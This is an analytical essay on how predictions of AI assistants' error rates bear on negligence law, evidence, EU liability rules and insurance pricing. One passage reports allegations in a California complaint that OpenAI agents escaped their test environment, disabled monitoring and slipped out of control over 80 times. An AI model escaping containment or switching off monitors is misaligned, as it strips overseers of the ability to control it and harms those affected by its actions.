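In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard, *B*, with the probability that the barge would break away, *P*, multiplied by the loss if it did, *L*. Under his formula, an owner is negligent to skip a precaution if

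*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a human check of one of the assistant's answers costs 50 cents and always catches a mistake. As in the earlier example, one error in 20 costs a customer money, $400 on average. An average query has a 2% chance of error, so the expected harm is 0.02 × 1/20 × $400 = $0.40, and the formula doesn't require a check. If a predictor gives a query a 10% chance of error, the expected harm rises to $2.00, which is enough to require a check.

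The predictor estimates only part of *P*: the chance of a wrong answer, but not the chance that a wrong answer does harm.

The formula also includes all the harm, while an insurer pays only for harm that leads to a claim. If one harmed customer in ten makes a claim, the company expects to pay just 20 cents on the riskier query. It would save money by skipping the 50-cent check, even though a court using the formula would call that negligent.

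Courts rarely do the arithmetic in Learned Hand's negligence formula. Hand himself wrote in 1949 that the probability and severity of an injury could hardly ever be quantified. An error predictor would help estimate the probability, but judges usually tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable without citing an error rate. Air Canada's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's webpage ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt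 received C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Test results showing few mistakes on bereavement questions might have helped the airline show that it had taken reasonable care. But someone could have caught this mistake by comparing the chatbot's answer with the webpage, so *B* was probably very small.

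### When does a prediction count as knowledge?

A company is negligent only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened. Everyone knows that language models make mistakes, so the argument is about how specific the company's knowledge has to be.

In May 2025, a Georgia court decided that OpenAI was not negligent merely because it released ChatGPT with the general knowledge that it would invent facts. The radio host Mark Walters had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he stood accused of embezzlement. The court said that his argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, according to the excerpts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters would have lost anyway, because the journalist didn't believe the story and Walters had suffered no damage. But he also had no evidence of what precautions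 a reasonable company would have taken. In a later case, a tested error predictor with a known cost might help to provide that evidence.

A warning about one person is more specific than a predicted error rate. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in the Delaware Superior Court, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools made 22 false statements about him after he wrote twice to the company's legal department. The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, partly because the letters might be evidence that Google knew about the problem. A judge has to assume the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling was not a finding that they are.

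On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*, 2026). A similar summary had appeared even after the companies it concerned sent Google a formal warning. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle, though Google plans to appeal. Google's spokesperson said that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. Even if that is true, a low average error rate is little help to a company that has already been warned about a particular false claim.

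A high predicted risk is more specific than the general knowledge in Walters's case but less specific than the personal warnings in Starbuck's. It marks a query as riskier than most without showing what the mistake will be. None of these courts had to decide whether that is specific enough. The "conceivable diligent method" standard in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is much stricter than the one the Georgia court applied.

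### Why a company might prefer not to know

In an earlier illustration, a fairly good predictor flagged 100,000 of the assistant's million queries, including 10,600 that the assistant answered wrongly. If one error in 20 does harm, 530 customers a year lose money on answers that the company's own software had marked as risky. Any of them who sued could ask for the record of those flags.

Checking every flagged query at 50 cents would cost $50,000 and prevent $212,000 of harm. But the company would avoid only about 53 claims, worth $21,200, so it saves money by not checking. Its legal risk is lower still if it never runs the predictor, because then there is no record that it ignored a warning.

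California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in gives companies a reason to worry about such documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, and later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices, so the case may never produce a ruling on negligence.

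*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general's evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company partly by pointing to its published technical reports. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes an earlier suit, which similarly alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Lawyers who read both complaints might well advise their clients to put less in writing.

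Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that in cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by insurers have occasionally stopped investigators from telling a hacked company what went wrong, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The company is then less likely to fix the fault.

US evidence law solves part of the problem. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the victim generally can't use the change to prove that the company had been negligent. But the rule covers only such changes, so it doesn't protect a risk score from before the accident.

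A company that didn't know its AI's error rate could also be liable, because negligence law considers what the company should have known. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could take the same view of a company that ignored a cheap and reliable error predictor. The court would first need evidence that the predictor was reliable on that company's work, and this evidence is often missing for AI agents.

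### How the law could encourage testing

One remedy is to protect people who report failures. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Trout and colleagues want disclosure to be compulsory for severe incidents.

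Anonymity helps engineers learn about failures, but it could also hide evidence from victims. Congress compromised in 2005 by making hospitals' reports to patient-safety organisations confidential, but not the original medical records. A similar rule for the support assistant might keep the company's analysis of its errors confidential and still let a customer obtain the log of her own conversation.

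Another option is a safe harbour, which gives a company legal protection if it meets a set standard. California's Senate Bill 813, which stalled in committee in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters of this approach now usually call the certifiers independent verification organisations. They could use an outside error predictor as one of their tools, and the legal protection would give developers a reason to want the test.

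The main objection is that victims may have to bear their losses themselves. The assistant's errors cost customers $400,000 a year, of which they claim $40,000. If a certificate gave complete immunity, they could recover nothing, even if the assistant had got much worse since the test. A weaker version would have the court presume that a certified company took reasonable care but let the customer prove otherwise, for instance by showing that the company ignored a fault it found later. That would keep some of the reward for testing while still letting harmed customers sue.

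Legislators could instead require every company to test, so that none gains by not knowing its error rate. The cost would be a greater burden for small companies. Grading 1,000 answers at an assumed $2 each costs $2,000, which is minor for a company with a million queries a year but ten times the expected annual loss of the small shop in the pricing example.

Trout favours no-fault liability for catastrophes. If a developer has to pay whether or not it was careless, evidence of carelessness matters less, so the developer has less reason to hide test results. He points to workers' compensation laws, which made US employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s, and reports that injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed in those years, so the laws can't explain the whole decline. Even under no-fault liability, developers would still have some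 reason to fear keeping records, because US courts can add punitive damages when a company knowingly ignored a danger.

### The rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict product liability to software. It covers products that enter the market or service after 8 December 2026, and the previous rules still apply to older products. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under the directive, according to DataGuidance's *EU* notice. Each member state must pass its own law to apply the directive, and some are late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament five days before the new rules were due to start.

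The directive covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data, so it wouldn't help the customer who lost $400. A developer could therefore be strictly liable if its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine or its agent deletes someone's family photos, but not if the agent deletes a company's database. For purely financial losses, customers still depend on contract law, negligence and other national rules.

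Where the directive does apply, it makes a claim easier to prove. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court then has to presume that the product is defective if:

- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

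If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Stored risk scores would be an obvious thing to request, but a company that never ran a predictor has none to disclose, so it still has some incentive to stay ignorant. However, one important defence lets a maker escape liability only if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so if an available predictor would have revealed the fault, the maker can't rely on never having used it.

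Under the directive, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win only by showing that a rival's chatbot makes half as many mistakes. She has to show that the chatbot that harmed her is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the directive sets no error rate for that standard.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which leaves those claims to national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*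 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a split in the Parliament over whether to bring the rules back.

Britain has a simpler rule for automated vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to show why the software failed. Error prediction would help the insurer set the premium and perhaps argue its later dispute with the manufacturer, where both sides can afford experts.

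The same approach might work for the support assistant, but an insurer that paid first for every disputed answer would have to decide which answers were wrong.

### Would a court accept the prediction?

In US federal courts and most state courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the expert's method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether experts generally accept it.

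An error predictor can do well on testing and error rates because researchers can compare its forecasts with graded answers. Zhou and colleagues built classifiers with a calibration error between 0.01 and 0.04. But they tested them on benchmark questions, and a judge would want results on questions like the customer's. There is also no agreed standard for building a predictor or choosing the answers to test it on.

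A prediction about one agent run would be much easier to challenge. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early in a run, most predictors were barely better than chance at distinguishing failed from successful runs of the same task. An expert would mislead the jury by presenting a pooled AUROC of 0.94 as proof that a company should have stopped a particular run, and a well-prepared opponent could explain why.

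The *Daubert* criteria don't require anyone to explain a predictor's inner workings. Doctors can show that a drug works before they know how it works, and an opponent could similarly test a black-box predictor on fresh examples. The opponent would need access to the predictor, however, and its seller may want to keep the model secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered such secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't see how the company calculated it. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to let them determine the sentence, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. One warning is that the score comes from group data, so it can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular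 high-risk person.

*Loomis* concerned sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply, so it doesn't settle what a judge would do in a civil trial. The court's warning about groups fits error prediction well, though, because a 10% risk of error describes a group of similar queries, not one customer's question.

Many small disputes will never get this kind of scrutiny. The tribunal in Moffatt's case can accept evidence that a court would exclude, and it worked from a screenshot and some emails. It also assumed that evidence Air Canada didn't provide about its fares would have hurt the airline's case. A company that keeps risk scores but refuses to produce them might face the same assumption.

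Judges may also see much weaker evidence than a tested predictor's estimate. Starbuck's complaint relies partly on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. The Delaware judge accepted that this was possible, which was enough at that early stage. A trial would require proof, and language models are often bad at identifying their own errors.

### From a general rate to one customer's loss

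Even an accurate error rate doesn't prove what caused a particular loss. Leung and colleagues list possible causes of an AI-related loss, including the model's output, a malicious instruction, a compromised tool, a supplier's failure and a person's decision to rely on the system. Two customers might each lose $400 for different reasons, and the company might be responsible for only one loss.

Suppose a careless update raises the assistant's error rate from 2% to 3%, and a customer who then receives a wrong answer sues over the update. Of the 30,000 errors a year, 20,000 would have happened without the update, so judging by the error rate alone, the chance that the update caused hers is one in three. In a civil case, she usually has to show that the update more likely than not caused the error. If every customer relied on this figure, the company would pay for none of the 10,000 extra errors.

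In general, if a change raises the error rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁ and prevents no errors, the share of errors that it caused is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

This share exceeds one half only when the error rate more than doubles. Judges applied this reasoning when the *Daubert* case returned to a lower court in 1995. They required evidence that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and the families lost.

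The causal questions can also concern events outside the AI system. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews had falsely said the state attorney general was suing the installer. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Wolf River claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. It says one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed a deadline, without deciding whether the statements were defamatory or caused the losses.

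An error predictor might show that the summaries are often wrong about small companies' legal records, which could help Wolf River argue that Google should have taken more care. But it can't show why customers left, so Wolf River would need evidence from those customers to prove losses of $24.7 million, the equivalent of about 165 contracts of $150,000.

When the dispute is about the software, the parties can often get better evidence than a general error rate by rerunning the customer's question. Suppose the assistant's old version answers it wrong in 10 of 100 attempts and the updated version in 70. By the same formula, the chance that the update caused her wrong answer is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 86%. She could win on that evidence even though the overall error rate rose only from 2% to 3%. The test requires the company to have kept her exact question, the documents the assistant consulted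 and a working copy of the old version.

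## Where would the data come from, and how long would it stay valid?

The records that could settle one customer's lawsuit would also help an insurer set the premium, but no single organisation holds all of them.

| Record | Who holds it | What the insurer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | The company, and often the model's provider | What customers ask and what the assistant tells them |
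| Grades | Nobody, until someone pays for grading | How often the assistant errs |
| Number of queries | The company and the provider | How much use the premium has to cover |
| Model version, instructions, tools | The provider knows the model, the company the rest | Whether old results still apply |
| Harm | The customer | How many errors cost someone money |
| Claims and payments | The company and its insurers | What errors cost the insurer |

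Insurers currently see little of this data. CSIS quotes a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that "little data on AI usage is currently collected during underwriting." Most of the survey answers reflected opinion rather than data.

The company may not know about its own failures either. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent often keeps running and produces plausible but wrong results instead of crashing. In the support assistant's logs, most of the 20,000 errors a year would look like ordinary conversations.

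### Incidents without a denominator

Public databases of AI failures can't supply the missing data. The AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and volunteers, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's mostly automated tracker counted 435 in one month in early 2026. The support assistant in the running example alone harms 1,000 customers a year, but few journalists would report a $400 loss.

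An insurer can't turn a count of incidents into a rate without knowing how many times something could have gone wrong. Cohen and Mithal note that without this denominator, a rising count could mean more use of AI, more harm per use or more reporting.

The rate of harm also depends on the denominator. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* shows that in medicine, the same harms give different rates per AI-assisted decision and per patient visit involving AI. The support assistant's 100 claims a year are one per 10,000 queries, or one per 2,500 conversations if customers ask four questions each. The insurer can use either rate for pricing if it measures use in the same unit.

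Press coverage also gives a distorted picture of trends. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the AI Incident Database to infer which phase of risk self-driving cars were in, then compared the result with reports that California law requires. The two agreed barely more than they would by chance (kappa = 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Public records rarely include dollar amounts, and the known amounts come from unusual cases. CSIS's examples include the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives. That loss came from fraud, not from an error by Arup's own AI system, so it doesn't help estimate what a bad answer from a support assistant would cost.

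### Are AI systems failing less often?

Trout and colleagues tried to estimate how the incident rate was changing without knowing the true rate. They combined press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic into one index, and user numbers, messages, computing volume, and business spending on AI models into another. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year. The ratio of incidents to usage therefore fell to about 44% of its previous level each year, reaching about 20% of its starting level after two years.

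The lead author's employer, the insurer AIUC, did the analysis and benefits if the risk looks manageable. But the report lists the weaknesses in detail:

- Three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistical trend.
- The incident index mixes actual harm with blocked attempts and unproven allegations.
- Most of the usage figures describe consumers, while the insurance is for businesses.
- Businesses have reasons to hide their failures, so nobody knows the true number.

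The ratio fell in 44 of 45 recalculations that left out one or two data sources. This suggests that the decline doesn't depend on the choice of sources, but the recalculations can't correct a bias that several sources share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press reports a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if reliability stayed the same. In the one comparison that used a single company's data, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have hidden some of the improvement.

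An insurer shouldn't cut its price per query by 80% on this evidence. Trout and colleagues also think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. If incidents per query fell by 80% while the average loss per incident rose fivefold, the expected loss per query would stay the same.

### How a predictor goes out of date

Besides failing overnight when the provider replaces the model, an error predictor can decline slowly as the company's customers change. The overall error rate is

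P(error) = Σ P(*x*) × P(error | *x*),

where P(*x*) is the share of queries of type *x* and P(error | *x*) is the error rate for that type. Either part can change.

Suppose again that the assistant errs on 3.6% of delivery questions and 0.4% of refund questions, and that each type makes up half the queries. If delivery questions grow to 80%, the overall error rate rises from 2% to about 3%. The insurer can detect this change in inputs without grading any answers, by comparing the mix of queries in this month's logs with last month's. For subtler changes, it can train a classifier to predict which month a query came from. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the queries have changed, though the change may be harmless, such as customers adding Christmas greetings.

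The insurer can reweight the old error rates for the new mix, as in the earlier battery example, as long as the old data include every type of query. It should also reweight the losses. In this example, the expected loss falls from $40,000 to about $21,000 a year even though errors rise by half, because delivery errors rarely lead to claims.

Suppose the mix of questions stays the same, but the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the assistant's documents. The assistant gives the same answers as before, but more of them are now wrong. The relation between input and error has changed. Comparing queries would not reveal this, so someone has to grade new answers against the new rule. If the error rate on refund questions rises from 0.4% to 4%, and errors lead to claims as often as before, the expected loss rises from $40,000 to $364,000.

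| What changes | Effect on the predictor | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or products | New mix of inputs | Query logs |
| Model version | Old error rates may no longer apply | Newly graded answers |
| Instructions or company rules | Old error rates may no longer apply | Newly graded answers |
| Tools, such as access to payments | New kinds of error, with new costs | Permissions and action logs |
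| Attackers' methods | Unfamiliar inputs that succeed more often | Unusual messages or payments |

### How many graded answers are enough?

Suppose the assistant's error rate has long been 1%, and the insurer wants to know whether an update has raised it to 2%. A standard formula for the number of answers to grade is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²,

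where *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. The 1.645 limits false alarms to one in 20, and the 0.84 gives a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise. The result is about 800, though an exact calculation gives closer to 900.

The insurer could grade 900 randomly chosen answers and raise an alarm if 15 or more are wrong. At a 1% error rate, it would expect nine errors and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. At 2%, it would expect 18 errors and raise the alarm about 80% of the time. Detecting a smaller rise, from 1% to 1.5%, takes about 2,800 answers. If the old version's error rate is unknown, the insurer would need about 1,800 answers from each version to tell 1% from 2%.

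At a million queries a year, the assistant produces 900 answers in about eight hours. Grading them at $2 and six minutes each would cost $1,800 and take 90 hours, so three people could finish within a week. Trout and colleagues write that large parts of the AI technology stack get rebuilt every few months, so a result obtained within a week would leave enough time to use it.

The small shop with 5,000 queries a year would need more than two months to produce 900 answers, and the model might have changed again by then. Grading the answers would cost far more than the shop's expected claims. Credibility weighting would take years to correct the shop's premium.

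Pooling graded answers across shops would help. If 1,000 such shops used the same model, each could grade ten answers on the day of an update, for $20 apiece. The insurer would have 10,000 graded answers and could quickly see whether the average error rate had risen, but it wouldn't know which shops' instructions worked badly with the new model.

Large clients face a similar problem if the insurer wants a separate rate for each type of query. Ten types would require 9,000 graded answers, which would cost $18,000, nearly half of the support assistant's expected annual loss.

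An AI grader would be cheaper, but small grading errors matter when failures are rare. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, a true error rate of 1% would be measured as about 2%. A person could recheck the rejected answers, about 18 in 900, but would miss any wrong answers the grader had accepted.

### What the logs leave out

A company may refuse to share its logs because they contain trade secrets, such as the instructions and documents behind its product. The logs also contain customers' names, addresses and bank details. Deleting personal details can make an answer impossible to grade. For example, a grader may need a customer's order history to tell whether she was owed a refund.

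Trout and colleagues argue that AI failure data are less sensitive than cyber security data, because an error rate doesn't identify anyone or help an attacker. That is true of the rate itself, but someone has to read the conversations to calculate it. An auditor could read them inside the company's systems and give the insurer only the grade, the type of query and the model version.

Even with access to the logs, an insurer may not see the errors that human reviewers corrected. In an earlier example, the riskiest 20% of queries had an error rate of 8% and the rest 0.5%. Suppose staff correct all the risky answers and the log keeps only what customers received. The recorded error rate is then 0.4%, and a predictor trained on the log would rate the riskiest queries as the safest. If the company later stopped the reviews to save money, the error rate would rise fivefold, to 2%.

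The company can avoid this by saving the assistant's original drafts for grading. But it can't tell from a draft how many customers would have lost money by acting on it. The same is true of a payment that a safety filter blocks.

To estimate how often risky answers would cause losses without review, the company could release a random 1% of them unreviewed and count each as 100 cases. Of 2,000 such answers, about 160 would be wrong, and eight customers would lose a total of $3,200. Eight losses would give only a rough estimate, and the company would have trouble explaining to a court why it had let them happen. Nobody should run this experiment on answers that involve large payments or medical advice.

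### Pooling incidents and usage

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public incidents with their own clients' records. US antitrust law allows insurers to pool claims data. The main obstacle is that each insurer hopes to price better than its rivals by keeping its data private. Cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. Trout and colleagues think AI insurers would give up less by sharing, because private data will go out of date within months. But pooled data will go out of date just as fast, so it will be less useful for setting prices.

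Like Trout and colleagues, CSIS proposes an incident database at NIST. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, in return for anonymity and some legal protection. This voluntary track is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year. A second, compulsory track would cover severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure, and would probably need an act of Congress. Illinois passed a narrower rule in July 2026 that gives developers of the most advanced AI 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

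The compulsory track would reduce the bias towards incidents that companies are willing to admit or journalists want to cover. CSIS expects actuaries to estimate base rates once enough reports accumulate, but they can't do that from reports alone, because a thousand reports of wrong refunds could come from ten million queries or ten billion. The reporting form would also need a question about how much each company uses its system.

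Existing schemes have other limits. The non-profit MITRE runs a confidential site for reporting AI incidents, but Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a site for malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning, not ordinary mistakes. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues expect regulators to keep much of that information to themselves.

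Model providers could supply the missing denominator, because they know how many requests a client sends. They also know which model version handles the requests, whether the content filter is on and which tools an agent calls. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers obtain such records, as car insurers do with mileage. The records could also show when a predictor is no longer valid, for example because a support assistant has started giving financial advice.

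A provider usually can't tell whether an answer was correct or whether a customer lost money. It also can't see queries that the client sends to a competitor or to models the client runs itself. But if clients agreed to share the usage records, an insurer could match them with its claims and calculate the number of claims per million queries, which neither the insurer nor the provider can do alone. That rate looks more useful for pricing than another list of incidents.

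### What anesthesiologists learned from claims

The Closed Claims Project is the most encouraging precedent for pooling. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries. Their professional society started the project in 1984 to find out why. Cheney (1999), in *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project*, describes how volunteer anesthesiologists visited insurers, read the files of finished claims and filled in a standard form without names. By 1999 they had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations. (Cheney directed the project.)

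The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped under spinal anesthesia. Six of the patients died and the others suffered brain damage. No single hospital would have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. The researchers recommended giving adrenaline earlier. Other claims revealed frequent breathing problems, and the society considered that evidence when it wrote standards for monitoring patients' oxygen and carbon dioxide.

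Deaths and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues report that patient deaths fell tenfold over the same period, to one in 100,000, and that insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. They say the project and similar efforts by mutual insurers are widely seen as a major cause of the improvement.

Cheney is more cautious because the project had no count of the anesthetics given, so it couldn't calculate a rate of injury. The share of severe claims could have fallen simply because people made more minor claims. If severe claims stayed at 56 while minor ones rose from 44 to 125, the share would also drop from 56% to 31%. Cheney thinks falling premiums point to a real reduction in severe injuries, but he says the data can't establish what caused it. Better monitoring equipment came into use in the same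 years. A later review, *Closed claims studies in anesthesia*, concludes that such data are unsuitable for calculating or comparing risk.

Insurance also deserves only part of the credit. High premiums gave doctors a reason to act, and insurers provided the files and later the discounts. But the doctors' society started the project, paid for all of it and wrote the standards.

An AI version would have to work much faster. An anesthesia claim took about five years from injury to closure, and a five-year-old AI claim would involve a model that hardly anyone still uses. That claim would be a poor basis for estimating a current model's error rate, but some causes of loss may outlast the model. If pooled claims showed that assistants often give outdated refund advice after a company changes its rules, insurers could require clients to test for that after every rule change, whichever model they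 use.

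## Who would have reason to distort the prediction?

An error predictor learns from records that companies supply, and those companies pay less for insurance if the records look good. Insurers and the predictor's maker can also have reasons to want an inaccurate prediction.

### When the buyer knows more than the insurer

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. The economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 how it can leave safe customers with too little cover.

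Suppose two companies are each worth $100,000 and have AI agents that might destroy $75,000 of data this year. The chance is 10% at the careful company and 30% at the careless one. To represent their dislike of risk, each company's utility is the square root of its wealth, so losing a dollar matters more when it has less left. The example ignores the insurer's expenses.

If the insurer charges both companies the average of their expected losses, full cover costs $15,000. The careful company expects to lose only $7,500, so it prefers to go uninsured. The insurer is left with the careless company and has to charge $22,500.

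The insurer could instead offer a choice between full cover at $22,500 and a smaller policy at the careful company's rate of ten cents per dollar of cover. The smaller policy has to be unattractive to the careless company. In thousands of dollars, the largest amount of cover *C* that achieves this solves

0.7 × √(100 − 0.1*C*) + 0.3 × √(25 + 0.9*C*) = √77.5,

which gives about 14.7.

| What the insurer can see | Careful company | Careless company |
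|---|---|---|
| Neither company's risk | $14,700 of cover for $1,470 | $75,000 of cover for $22,500 |
| Both companies' risks | $75,000 of cover for $7,500 | $75,000 of cover for $22,500 |

The careless company gets the same policy either way, but the careful one has to bear four-fifths of its loss because it can't prove it is careful. An accurate predictor that both sides trust would let the careful company buy full cover at a fair price.

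The problem returns if companies know something about their own risk that the prediction doesn't reflect. Suppose the predictor gives 1,000 companies a 10% risk, but the true risk is 5% for half of them and 15% for the rest. The predictor is still perfectly calibrated, since the average is 10%. If the companies know which half they are in, the safer ones will find the $7,500 premium too expensive and leave. The insurer then pays out an average of $11,250 on each remaining policy, which it sold for $7,500.

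A developer might know that an internal test went badly, or that next month's release will give the agent access to payments. It could also run the predictor on several of its products and apply for insurance only on those whose risk the predictor underestimates. An insurer can ask for every test result, guarantee the price only until the next version, and refuse claims from a client that concealed a result, if it discovers the concealment.

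Trout thinks that such gaps in knowledge could remain large, especially between insurers and AI developers. Companies that deploy someone else's model may have less of an advantage over insurers, because many don't know their own error rate. Selection can also favour the insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites research in which people who bought more insurance against natural disasters also took more precautions, apparently because they worried more. It is not known whether worried companies do the same.

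### When care stops paying

Moral hazard begins once the policy is in force. Suppose the company behind the support assistant could cut its claims from 100 a year to 50 by spending $10,000 on checking refund answers. Each claim costs $400. The table shows how much the company itself would save if the premium stayed the same.

| Policy | Company's saving | Is the check worth $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
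| No insurance | $20,000 | Yes |
| Full cover | $0 | No |
| Co-payment: company pays 20% of each claim | $4,000 | No |
| Deductible: company pays the first $250 of each claim | $12,500 | Yes |

A deductible works well here because the claims are small. If the assistant leaked bank details and caused a $5 million loss, a $250 deductible would make no difference, whereas a 20% co-payment would cost the company $1 million. A start-up might not have $1 million, and then the threat of paying it would have little effect.

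The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz object that deductibles and co-payments are an absence of insurance. They have a point, since the policy with the $250 deductible pays only $15,000 of the original $40,000 in claims. Trout replies that even small payments can change behaviour out of proportion to their size. He also cites studies of pollution insurance, which sometimes increased frequent, minor pollution but seems to have reduced the risk of catastrophes such as oil spills, because insurers put more effort into preventing losses that could ruin them.

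Monitoring lets an insurer charge more for carelessness instead of reducing cover. The best evidence comes from car insurance. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a programme in which drivers could let a large US insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. They had data on more than a million drivers, according to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and volunteers became 30% safer while monitored. Volunteers paid lower premiums, and the insurer made more profit.

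So monitoring reduced both adverse selection and moral hazard, but measuring people while they know they are being watched can make their risk look lower than it is. A driver who normally costs $1,000 a year in claims would look like a $700 driver during the trial. Similarly, a company could assign extra staff to review its assistant's answers during a month of testing, then move them elsewhere. An insurer can avoid this by monitoring for the whole policy, which should be easier with software that already logs every query than with a device in a car.

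Many drivers were reluctant to take part, so the insurer had to offer large discounts. Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule forcing the insurer to publish its monitoring data. Under that rule, the insurer had less reason to collect the data, and consumers ended up worse off. This result comes from a model of one market, but requiring AI insurers to pool their records could have a similar effect, because an insurer that has to share every graded answer with its rivals may pay for fewer of them.

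### Tuning the system to the score

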